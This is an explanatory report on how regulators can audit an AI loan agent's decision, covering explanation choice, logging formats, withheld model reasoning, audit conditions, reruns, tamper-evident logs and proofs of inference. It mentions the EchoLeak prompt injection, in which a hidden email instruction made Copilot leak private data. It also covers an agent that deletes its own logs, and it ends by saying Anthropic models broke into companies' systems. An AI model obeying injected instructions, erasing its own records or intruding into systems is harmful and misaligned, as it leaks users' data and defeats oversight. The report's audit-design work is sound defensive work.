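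Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and so can a single method with different settings or comparison data. For a complicated model, there is usually no agreed correct explanation to check them against. A bank that chooses the method, settings and data can therefore pick an explanation that suits it without stating anything demonstrably false. An applicant, who sees only the result, has no way to object. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly for discrimination and would not need the explanation.

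Language models make it even easier to choose among explanations. The bank could ask its agent 20 times in month 14 why it refused the loan, get 20 answers that might each be plausible, and send the regulator the one that sounds best.

But the plumber's case only partly meets the argument's conditions. On the morning of the refusal, the bank and its loan officer both mostly want a correct decision, so neither has much reason to choose a misleading explanation. By month 14, the bank may face a penalty, and its interests conflict with the regulator's. Their interests may still overlap, for example if the bank needs to know what went wrong to try to recover its costs from the agent's supplier.

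The explanation is also less ambiguous than a list of SHAP scores, because the policy states the minimum in writing and anyone can repeat the division. But the question of why the agent used six is about the model itself, and the argument applies fully to it.

The bank also loses much of its freedom to choose an explanation if it keeps the text the agent wrote that morning, because nobody at the bank knew then what the regulator would ask. The bank or its supplier had already decided how to instruct the agent and what to log, so some influence remains, but that influence is harder to use for one particular complaint.

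If the regulator can have the original model rerun on the original inputs, it can test the agent by removing the missing statement as a factor, changing the plumber's occupation, and counting the refusals. Bordt and colleagues are right that such tests would be better evidence than anything the agent wrote. But the regulator cannot try every edit, and the agent's text can help it choose. Here the text mentions "income over six months" and the file has only five statements, so the regulator could start with the missing statement.

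## What must be logged for an agent's decision to be reconstructed?

A regulator can compare the agent's reasons with the five statements, or have the agent run again, only if the bank's software saved the data needed to do so on the morning of the refusal. Most agent software saves some data, but engineers usually design its logs to find out why a task was slow, expensive or broken, so even a log that is good enough for that may not contain the statements.

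### What a typical trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes formats that companies use to monitor their software. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed entry for one operation. The span for an agent's whole run contains a span for each call to the model or to a tool.

Two documents list the fields for each kind of span: OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Some fields are required or recommended. Others are *opt-in*, which means the software records them only if someone turns them on. In the versions of April 2026, the fields for the loan agent would divide like this:

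| Entry | Required or recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | Agent's name and version, model, settings, amount of text processed | Bank's instructions, messages to and from the model, list of available tools |
| Search for the lending policy | Which data source the agent searched | The search query and the documents it returned |
| Request to the account system | Tool's name, an identifier for the call, any error | The months requested and the statements returned |

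With the default settings, the log would record that the account system's tool ran that morning, how long it took, and that it raised no error. A reply with five statements is still valid, so the entry would not show that one was missing.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often large and sensitive, and storing it can be costly or conflict with privacy rules. For live systems that handle a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The bank's engineers could then see how long each step took without seeing the plumber's finances. But the April document listed a common way of recording those references as still to be written.

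Even with the optional fields turned on, the log may not hold a full copy, because the software may shorten long messages or record only an identifier and a relevance score for a retrieved document. If the bank later puts a new lending policy under the same identifier, the log will point to the wrong text.

The format is also unsettled. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that in late August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Someone reading a log 14 months later may first have to find out which version of the format it used.

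### Reasoning that the bank never receives

The bank may not be able to log its agent's stated reasoning. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, no setting returns the raw text. A customer can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models this is off by default. The full reasoning is returned only in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can pass it back to the model at the next step. On several models, a request to repeat the internal reasoning in the answer might be refused.

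OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and returns an encrypted copy when a customer chooses not to have responses stored. It offers summaries, but software that relies on them needs to check that they arrive. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported that "concise" summaries had started coming back empty.

A summary is a weaker record than the text it replaces. Suppose the agent wrote, "Income over six months is €12,500, so €2,083 a month." The other model might summarise this as "Calculated average income and compared it with the minimum." This is accurate but omits the words that would have led the regulator to the missing statement. Summarising can also make the explanation unfaithful, because the summarising model may omit or misstate something even if the original reasoning was sound.

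Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for returning summaries. The bank could save the encrypted copy, but would then depend on the supplier being able and willing to decrypt it 14 months later. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could keep everything the model wrote.

### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor has to reach and work backwards to the evidence it requires. In the verdict, the auditor identifies an action and its context, determines whether the action complied with a stated policy, names who was responsible, and indicates how far the record can be trusted. The paper sets out a condition for each of these parts.

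*Action recoverability* means that someone can use the record to reconstruct the actions that matter under the policy. The paper measures coverage, the share of those actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields preserved for each one. If the loan agent took five such actions and the log has an entry for each, coverage is 5/5, or 100%. If reconstructing an action requires the tool, the time, the request and the result, and each entry has only the tool and the time, fidelity is 2/4, or 50%, and the regulator can't tell what data the agent received.

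*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the stages of a run, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log held only the final email, it would look like an ordinary message. The paper measures both the share of stages recorded and the amount of missing activity, because a log that covers 90% of the stages may be missing one step or a thousand.

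*Policy checkability* means that a program could use the record to determine whether the agent followed a rule. *Responsibility attribution* means that the record traces an action from the component that carried it out to the person or organisation that initiated it. Tracing an action this way is difficult when agents delegate work to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing authorisation software typically keeps only one member of the delegation chain, usually the most recent caller. Tallam proposes keeping one structured record per decision, with the whole chain included.

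The last condition is *evidence integrity*, or how well the log is protected against later changes, which ranges from no protection to digital signatures. The other four conditions depend on it, since a complete log is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally proved that these five conditions are enough, or yet tested all of them together in an audit of a single deployed system. They also give no figure for how complete a record must be. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "approval must come before sending", so it does not address whether the bank treated self-employed applicants fairly.

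None of the conditions requires the record to show why the agent acted. The plumber's file could contain the instructions, the five statements, the division by six and the refusal, and meet all five conditions, without showing why the agent ignored the gap. This limits the paper's claim that complete fields largely take care of interpretability. The regulator could establish whether the agent broke the bank's rules and who answers for it, but would need the agent's reasoning or a rerun to investigate the cause.

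### How one missing field can leave a rule undecidable

Under the paper's third condition, checking a rule against a log can have three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable from the log. A verdict of compliance or violation requires every field the rule needs to be recorded in all the entries that could bear on the rule. If even one of those fields appears in none of these entries, the rule is undecidable.

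Suppose bank policy requires an officer to approve every refusal before the letter goes out. To check compliance, the regulator needs to know who reviewed the refusal, what they decided and when, and when the letter went out. The bank's log records the time of the letter and details every model and tool call, but it has no field for approval.

The software writes identical log entries whether the officer reads the message and clicks "approve" at 10:14 or nobody reviews the file and the refusal letter still goes out at five. No analysis of the log can show whether she approved the refusal, however many entries there are. OpenTelemetry's April tables for agent runs and tool calls had no approval field, so a bank that filled in every listed field would still have this problem unless it added its own approval field.

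Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from their definition. The definition is also stricter than necessary in some cases. Suppose the rule requires both an officer's approval and a credit report less than 30 days old. If the log shows that the report was 90 days old, the bank broke the rule, even if nobody can tell whether the officer approved. A missing field makes a rule undecidable only when the remaining fields are consistent with both compliance and violation.

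Evidence outside the log may also settle whether the letter was approved. If the bank could show that its software that day could not send a letter without approval, the letter itself would be good evidence of approval. An access log showing that the officer opened the message would not settle it.

Adding an approval field solves the problem only if the software always fills it in. A blank could mean that nobody approved the refusal or that the software failed to record the approval. The paper describes a similar ambiguity for whole stages of a run and suggests that explicit markers for the start and end of each stage may be necessary. For the loan, the software could write "review opened" and "review closed without approval", so that the regulator could tell a missing approval from a missing record. These entries take little storage, but before the agent starts work, someone has to list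 the fields needed to check each of the bank's rules.

### What an incident report should contain

Investigators also need information that no rule requires. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, look for three kinds of causes. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, *contextual factors* from its task and surroundings, and *cognitive errors* from how it handled information, without implying that it thinks like a person. They then list the information that would help to identify each kind of cause or reconstruct the incident. Some of it can be found later, but much of it exists only if someone captured it at the time:

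| Category | Information | If nobody captured it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Available if old versions survive and someone knows which was in use |
| | User prompts and outside information, such as web pages and tool replies | Usually lost, unless the other party kept a copy |
| | Logs from the software around the model, such as filters | Lost |
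| | The model's reasoning, responses and actions | Lost, apart from visible effects such as a letter |
| | Times, identifiers and locations | Sometimes available from other systems |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs and code | Available while the developer keeps them |
| | Exact version, settings and random seed | Usually lost |
| | Access to the model | Available while the supplier keeps the model |
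| Tool information | Tool's identity, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | Often available from archived documentation |
| | User data stored by the tool | Lost once the data changes, unless the tool keeps a history |
| | State of the tool before, during and after use | Usually lost |
| | Errors and known limitations | Errors are usually lost; limitations may be documented |

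Ezell and colleagues would have every report include the exact model version, basic facts about the tools, and a log with sensitive parts removed. Developers and the companies that use their agents would keep the complete inputs and outputs and provide them if an investigator asked.

The state of a tool is easy to overlook. In the earlier study of people supervising a web agent, a saved copy of the shopping cart would have exposed the agent's miscount. A list of available tools can mislead, because the loan agent might have been able to request tax returns without doing so. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore recommends recording which tools an agent used during an incident.

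A tool's provider may have evidence that the agent's operator lacks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that both could keep logs, since the operator's may better show how a tool affected the agent, and the provider's may better show the effects of the tool itself. If the bank's trace contains five statements, the account system's log could show whether the system sent only those five or also a sixth that was lost on the way.

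Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. When agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, they recommend the longer period from the start. In 2025, they reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so the bank could not count on its supplier to have a copy in month 14.

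### Running the agent again

To rerun the loan agent from the moment the statements arrived, the bank needs the same model version, the same input up to that point, and the same settings. The input includes the system prompt, the policy text, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. The settings include *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the *seed*, a number that starts the random sequence. The bank also needs the same version of the surrounding software, because a different version might format the statements differently before passing them to the model.

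A customer may request a model by a general name and receive whichever version the supplier currently offers. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. The bank would need the second field, which OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require.

The rerun also has to use the saved replies from the agent's tools. If it contacted the account system again in month 14, the agent would get the plumber's current statements, which might now include the missing one. If it used the letter-sending tool again, the plumber might receive a second refusal.

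Even with all of this, a hosted model may not give the same output. OpenTelemetry says that reusing a seed makes the same result only "more likely". One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

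Suppliers process requests from many customers together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences in the calculations are usually tiny. But if two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

*Deterministic serving* prevents this by keeping the order of calculation the same no matter how many other requests the server is handling. The same input then gives the same output if the model, software, hardware and settings are also the same, though serving is usually slower. This makes a rerun a useful check on the log. If the agent reproduces its original message word for word, the saved inputs are probably complete. A mismatch means something is missing or has changed, whereas with ordinary serving it might just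 be due to rounding.

Deterministic serving can't reproduce a decision if the supplier has deleted the model. The counterfactual tests described earlier also need the original model and inputs, but small random differences between runs do little harm because each test relies on many runs.

### Text or activations?

A complete record of what happened inside the model would include its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer for every *token* (a short piece of text). Researchers use activations to trace how a model reached an answer, as Anthropic did for a model adding 36 and 59. Activations could help explain why the agent used six, but they take up far more space than text.

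Suppose an agent makes 200 model calls, each adding 5,000 tokens to its working text, for a total of 1,000,000 tokens. Assume that each token takes four bytes as text, that the model has 80 layers, and that the bank stores 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer for each token.

| What the bank stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The text, once | 1,000,000 × 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| The text, with the full history saved again at every call | 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) × 4 bytes | 402 MB |
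| One set of activations per layer | 1,000,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 1.31 TB |

In this example, the activations take up about 330,000 times as much space as the text. Even saving the whole history again at every call uses less than half a gigabyte. The ratio depends on the model. A full record of the model's internal calculations would be larger still, because each layer produces more than one set of numbers.

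The run for the plumber's application is much shorter. At 20,000 tokens, its text would take 80 KB and its activations about 26 GB. For 100,000 applications of that length, the bank would need 8 GB for the text and 2.6 million GB for the activations. Storage cost is therefore a good reason not to keep activations for every loan, but the text is so small that the bank has little reason to discard it on those grounds.

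Investigators may be able to recover a model's activations later even if nobody stored them, because the activations follow from the model's parameters and the text it processes. An investigator who has both can run the saved text, including the words the agent wrote, back through the model. The model does not have to choose the same words again, because the investigator supplies them. With deterministic serving, the recomputed activations would match the originals exactly, and otherwise they would usually be very close.

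If the model in the example had 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one copy would be 140 GB and could be used to recompute the activations for every loan. But a bank that uses a hosted model has neither its parameters nor its raw reasoning. Only the supplier could recompute the activations, and only if it had kept that version of the model and could still read the reasoning.

### Finding the step that went wrong

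A trace can show every step without showing which one caused the failure. Investigators usually look for a step where a correction would have changed the outcome, and there may be several. With the plumber's loan, the outcome would have changed if the account system had returned the sixth statement, the agent had divided by five, or the officer had stopped the letter.

A trace that leaves out the content may not narrow down the reason for an agent's decision at all. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email with hidden instructions to extract private information. From public information, they could tell that the software around the model had failed to filter incoming instructions and outgoing confidential data, but not whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for a trusted user's or had recognised them as malicious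 and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the model's reasoning.

When several agents work together, investigators may not know which one wrote a faulty passage. Nian and colleagues report on a method that slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words so that an auditor with the right key can later identify its text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the figure fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Guessing among four or five agents would achieve about the same, but the other methods scored at most 4.2%, which suggests that the measure was stricter than simple guessing. An operator must also set up the method before the agents start writing. Even when the method correctly identifies the agent that wrote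 a passage, that agent may have only repeated an error it received from another.

Ezell and colleagues divide a single agent's cognitive errors into four types, any of which could explain the plumber's refusal. The agent may have missed that there were only five statements (an error of observation), or noticed this without seeing that it affected the average (an error of understanding). It may have considered both divisors and picked the wrong one (an error of decision-making), or chosen five and then typed six into the calculator (an error of execution).

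The default log would not distinguish between these possibilities. If it also included the tool's inputs and results, the regulator could see that five statements arrived and that the agent entered six. The raw reasoning, if faithful, might then show whether the agent had noticed the gap. If the saved system prompt said "divide total income by six", the agent had followed its instructions, and the regulator would next question whoever wrote them.

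## How can a later reader tell whether a record was altered?

The regulator can find the mistake because the plumber's file shows five statements and a division by six. If somebody changed "five" to "six", the refusal would look correct, since €12,500 over six months is €2,083. The regulator would have no reason to look further. Before relying on the file, the regulator therefore needs evidence that it still matches what the bank's software wrote that morning.

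### Who might change it

An outsider who breaks into the bank's systems may want to delete the entries that show how they got in. They usually arrive after the log has begun and may control a machine for only a few hours.

The bank, as operator, has permanent access to the record and, by month 14, a stronger motive to alter it. A manager with an administrator's password could change "five" to "six" in seconds.

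An AI agent can alter its own log if the account it runs under can write to the folder that holds the log. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete old log files along with other files, without trying to hide anything.

Storing the log where the agent has no access keeps the agent from altering it and makes tampering harder for outsiders. It does not protect the log from the operator, who decides who has access. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

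### Append-only storage and hash chains

*Append-only* storage lets users add entries but not change or delete old ones. This is enough protection against an agent that can only add entries. But an administrator can often switch the restriction off, or replace the original file with an edited copy. The file itself would show no sign of the change.

A *hash chain* puts the evidence in the file. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint:

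h_i = H(h_{i-1} || m_i)

Here m_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Take the previous fingerprint (0 at the start), multiply it by 31, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The log of the loan refusal has four entries, and the manager changes the second:

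| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 contains "6" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent requests 6 statements | 006 | 006 |
| 2. Account system returns 5 statements | 191 | 192 |
| 3. Agent calculates an average of €2,083 | 004 | 035 |
| 4. Agent refuses a loan of €15,000 | 124 | 085 |

If the manager changes only the text of entry 2, the regulator calculates a fingerprint of 192 where the file has 191. If he also replaces 191 with 192, the fingerprint of entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the edit, he has to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end.

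He can rebuild the chain because the formula is public. A computer can recalculate a real chain of a million short entries in seconds. His rebuilt chain ends in 085 and passes every check. The regulator can detect the change only if it knows from another source that the original chain ended in 124.

A chain also doesn't show whether someone has deleted entries from its end. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a way for agents from different organisations to identify themselves and account for their actions, reports a short test of such a chain. The check detected changes to an entry's model, time or tool, and a forged signature. It did not detect the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the last entry in the loan file showed that the officer had opened the agent's message, the bank could remove it without breaking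 the chain.

### Keys that change

The logging software can make rebuilding harder by mixing a secret key into each fingerprint, because someone without the key can't calculate a valid replacement. But the software needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine may find the key there.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a remedy in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997). The software regularly replaces the key with a new one calculated from it, for example k_{i+1} = H(k_i), and erases the old key. A hash is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, so an intruder who finds the current key cannot work out earlier ones. Someone who breaks into the bank at noon can forge entries from noon onwards but not the ones from 10:12. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*.

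Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) applies the same idea to logs on a machine that an attacker might later capture. A separate trusted machine keeps the starting key, calculates the later keys from it, and checks the log.

This protection depends on the software erasing the old keys. If the bank saved a copy of the starting key on the first day, it could forge the entire log. Changing the keys therefore protects against an intruder who gains access later, but not against an operator who had access from the start.

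Digital signatures have a similar limit. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the regulator doesn't need a secret key. But a bank that still holds its private key can sign a changed log as easily as the original. The top step on Nian and colleagues' scale is therefore much stronger if someone other than the operator holds the private key.

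### Merkle trees and published roots

Checking one entry in a simple chain can require a large part of the log. A regulator with a question about one plumber would have to process entries about thousands of other customers.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For the four loan entries, the software calculates one fingerprint per entry, then one for entries 1 and 2 together and another for entries 3 and 4. It combines those two into a single *root*. To show that entry 2 belongs to the log, the bank gives the regulator that entry, the fingerprint of entry 1, and the combined fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. The regulator can recalculate the root from these and compare it with the one on record.

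The proof for four entries contains two fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, it contains 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied such trees to logging in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They estimated that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB with a classic hash chain, while their prototype did it with 3 KB. Their design also lets the operator prove that the log has changed only by adding entries at the end since an auditor last saw it.

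The fingerprints in a proof can leak a little information about other customers. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, warns that hashing does not hide a value that is easy to guess. If an entry contains only "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which matches the fingerprint. A secret random number added to each entry before hashing prevents this.

An operator who controls everything can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. The remedy is to give the root to someone outside the bank before anyone has a reason to change the log. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source logging package that can work with an outside *witness*, which periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The count also reveals whether someone later removed entries from the end. A witness run by the bank would prove the log's integrity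 to the bank but not to the regulator. This point is correct, though the package's developer, Brian Kuan, has a commercial interest in it because he hopes to run a paid witness service.

Suppose the bank sends a witness the message "four entries, 124" at noon. In month 14, the manager changes entry 2 and rebuilds the chain, which now ends in 085. The regulator asks the witness for the noon message and sees that the chain doesn't match. To hide this, the manager would also have to get the witness to change its copy.

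He could still have changed the entry undetected between 10:12 and noon, and the bank could shorten that period by publishing more often. The bank could also keep two versions of the log and send a different root to each witness. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses signed roots that observers can compare. Beshane recommends the same for AI logs, because otherwise someone with a valid key can show different histories to different people.

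The original log also can't be recovered from a mismatch. The regulator would know that the log had changed since noon, but would need a copy made before the change to learn that entry 2 used to contain a five.

### What an intact record can still get wrong

A published root shows that the log has not changed since publication, but the log may already have been wrong. If the agent falsely wrote "checked six months of statements" at 10:12, the chain preserves that entry as reliably as a true one. Beshane's software preserves the model name, user identity and time as another program supplied them, but does not verify them.

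The log may also be incomplete. Someone could remove an entry before publication, or the software might never have written it. Zorz points out that a chain can't prove that every record was written. The account system's own log could reveal such a gap if a different organisation keeps it.

The root also does not show that the agent's explanation was faithful. The regulator could be certain that the agent wrote "income is below the minimum" that morning and still not know whether income was the reason for the refusal.

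Some designs leave out the content that the regulator needs. Halo-record stores fingerprints and edited summaries of the data an agent handles, but not the raw data. This protects customers if someone steals the log. The fingerprint could confirm that a saved copy of the account system's reply is genuine, but if the bank has deleted the reply, the regulator can't recover the five statements from the fingerprint.

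### Signing every message

When several agents and people contribute to a bad outcome, each has a reason to dispute the log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes that each participant sign every message it sends. A message contains its author, its content, the effect the author intends, and references to the earlier messages it acts on, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what the author was responding to. A recorder collects the messages in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.

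After an incident, the software looks for messages without which the outcome would not have happened, and reruns the events to check. It then grades each participant's involvement from 0 to 1. If either of two commands would have caused the harm alone, the participants who issued them get ½ each. The grades need not add up to 1. In the plumber's case, the refusal would not have gone out if the agent had not divided by six, or if the officer had stopped it. If stopping wrong refusals was her duty, both she and the agent would get 1.

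The software finds a participant culpable only if it was involved and also broke a duty that the operator registered beforehand. The agent divided total income by six, so it complied if that was its registered duty, but not if its duty was to divide by the number of statements received. In Du and Chen's tests, changing only the registered duties reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the duties has a great deal of influence over who is blamed.

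Du and Chen's guarantees rest on three assumptions. First, the auditor can rerun the whole system exactly, which requires fixed models and deterministic serving. To achieve this, they had to process one request at a time. Second, participants influence each other only through recorded messages. Third, nobody steals a signing key. Du and Chen do not assume that holders of valid keys behave honestly.

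Under these assumptions, Du and Chen prove that the software never finds a participant culpable if the participant's own signed messages complied with its duties. Others can still conspire to make that participant a real cause of the harm, for example by agreeing to do damage only if the participant sends a certain routine message. In 600 simulated incidents, this attack always made the victim a cause, but the software never found the victim culpable and always identified the attacker. If someone destroys evidence, the software flags the gap, names the author of the missing message and reports a wider range of possible grades rather than an acquittal.

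The researchers also tested forged entries. When they removed the signatures from the log, the forgeries made an innocent participant appear responsible in all 450 tests. The same forgeries did not change the findings when the log was signed.

Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor who works from the record cannot see influence outside the recorded channel. When they moved 31% of the coordination between participants off the channel, 15.7% of the responsibility disappeared from the findings, although nobody got more blame than they deserved. At the bank, a manager might tell the officer over lunch to stop questioning refusals. The signed log would then show that the officer ignored a warning, but it would not show the manager's involvement.

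All of this evidence comes from simulations, in which language models solved school mathematics problems or robots had accidents in a virtual factory. The benefit also depends heavily on being able to rerun events. On a set of 184 ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of the method named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while language models that only read the logs did so 41.3% to 51.1% of the time. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may be closer to having logs it can't rerun than to the situation in the proofs.

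### What it costs to sign and save

Aegis adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call. Signing the entry accounts for only part of this, because the delay also includes a network request, a scan of the call and a policy check. The delay was longer than 23.1 milliseconds for one call in a hundred.

Other projects have measured smaller parts of the process. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) timed the cryptography alone. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) compared writing an audit entry to memory in a test setup with writing one to a database in a real product. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured the overhead of sealing a record separately from that of its other checks.

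| Source | What the figure covers | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Workflows* | One signature | 0.10 |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Audit entry, in memory | 0.04–0.06 |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Audit entry, to a database | 6.3 |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | 0.17 |
| *Proof of Execution* | Sealing the record | 0.8 |
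| *Proof of Execution* | All added steps | 2.7 |
| Nian and colleagues | Aegis, the whole check before a tool call | 8.3 |
| Beshane | Signed record, not yet safely on disk | 0.14 |
| Beshane | Signed record, safely on disk | 16.0 |

The projects used different hardware and included different steps, so the table can't be used to rank them. The cryptography appears to take well under a millisecond, and storage appears to take most of the time. Neither adds much to the seconds an agent already waits for its model to answer.

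The last two rows differ because an entry can seem to be saved when it isn't. When a program writes to a file, the operating system often keeps the data in memory before moving it to the disk. If the power fails before the move, the entry is lost even though the program reported success. Beshane argues that a system cannot promise that its evidence will survive a crash if it lets the action go ahead before saving anything. His software therefore returns a signed receipt that indicates whether the save has finished.

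Waiting for each log entry to be saved to disk reduced the software's capacity from about 27,200 requests a second to about 242. The wait was about 4 milliseconds with one worker, 16 with four and 32 with eight, because entries had to be saved one at a time to keep the log in order. If a save fails, the software stops instead of continuing with a gap in the record.

These results come from one computer and a simple test policy. Beshane built this version after an earlier version's published performance turned out not to match what its released prototype could do. "Saved" means saved only on that computer, so the record can still be lost if the disk is lost. An administrator could also replace the whole folder with an older copy that passes every check.

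The bank sends the plumber's loan letter hours after the decision, so it can wait 16 milliseconds for a receipt. If the bank also gave the plumber a copy of the receipt, he could later demand that it produce the matching entry. The bank could then not quietly drop that entry, even if it had not yet published a root.

### Proving which model produced the output

A signed log may include the name of the model used to refuse the loan, but the bank relies on its supplier for that name, and the supplier might have sent the request to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes this problem and a cryptographic way to address it. The supplier first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties the supplier to a specific set of model parameters. It then provides each response with a proof that the committed model generated it.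 Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the checker also learns nothing about the parameters.

Anthropic and its academic partners built the prototype FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system for smaller models. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg's comparison and from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

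| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text in the tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What the proof covers | By default, one token of the response | The whole response, including random choices of words |
| Computing cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
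| Time to check it | About 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the model's parameters | Yes | No |

The computing overheads of FlashProve and Sable are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's is measured against a fast commercial-style setup and Sable's against Solberg's own software. Sable's proofs can gradually reveal a model's parameters, so it suits open-weight models that anyone can download.

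A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. For 100,000 loan applications of that length, the bank would pay $6,400, which seems affordable, but the proofs would take up about 14 terabytes. The plumber's application from the earlier example, at 20,000 tokens, is longer than any text either project tested.

Both systems also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. A proof needs exact results, so the researchers converted the models to whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding differences that make ordinary output vary. According to Solberg, the most likely next token differed between FlashProve's converted model and the ordinary one at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure was 13.7%. A proof would show what produced the refusal that morning only if the bank's agent had been running on the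 converted model.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by recording the ordinary model's calculations as it runs and proving a random sample of them. This gives a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a supplier could get just under half of the calculation wrong on every response and still pass. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also use sampling, and cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but with weaker guarantees.

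The software may contain mistakes. The FlashProve team proved the security of its protocol in the proof-checking language Lean, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match.

A proof also doesn't establish when the model ran. Song notes that his proofs show that the supplier has a valid record of the calculation, not which chip performed it. In month 14, the supplier could run the committed model on an edited file with six statements and produce a valid proof of the refusal. To detect this, the regulator would need a fingerprint of the input that someone outside the bank had received on the morning of the refusal. Even with the right input, the proof would not show that the account system's reply was correct, since Song states that his proofs do not cover whether information from outside tools is true.

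### Proving how an explanation was made

The same kind of proof can cover an explanation. Bordt and colleagues objected that a company can choose whichever explanation method, settings or comparison data give it the most convenient answer. In response, *ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, has the company commit to a model and then prove in zero knowledge that it correctly ran a version of LIME, the method for estimating how much each input contributed, on that model. The company then can't use one model to refuse the plumber and another to produce a more acceptable explanation.

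The researchers tested the idea on small neural networks and on random forests, which combine many simple decision rules. Both are far smaller than the language model behind the loan agent. The proof also shows only that the company did the calculation correctly. LIME approximates a model's behaviour around one case, and a correctly calculated approximation can still miss the factor that mattered.

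The loan agent explains itself in sentences, so a proof of inference could show at most that the committed model wrote "income is below the minimum" when given that morning's file. To find out whether income was the reason for the decision, the regulator would still have to change the income in the file and run the agent again.

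## What have investigators been able to learn from the logs of AI incidents?

In 2026, Anthropic twice explained why its models had broken into real companies' systems. The second explanation contradicted the first, although both came largely from the same logs.

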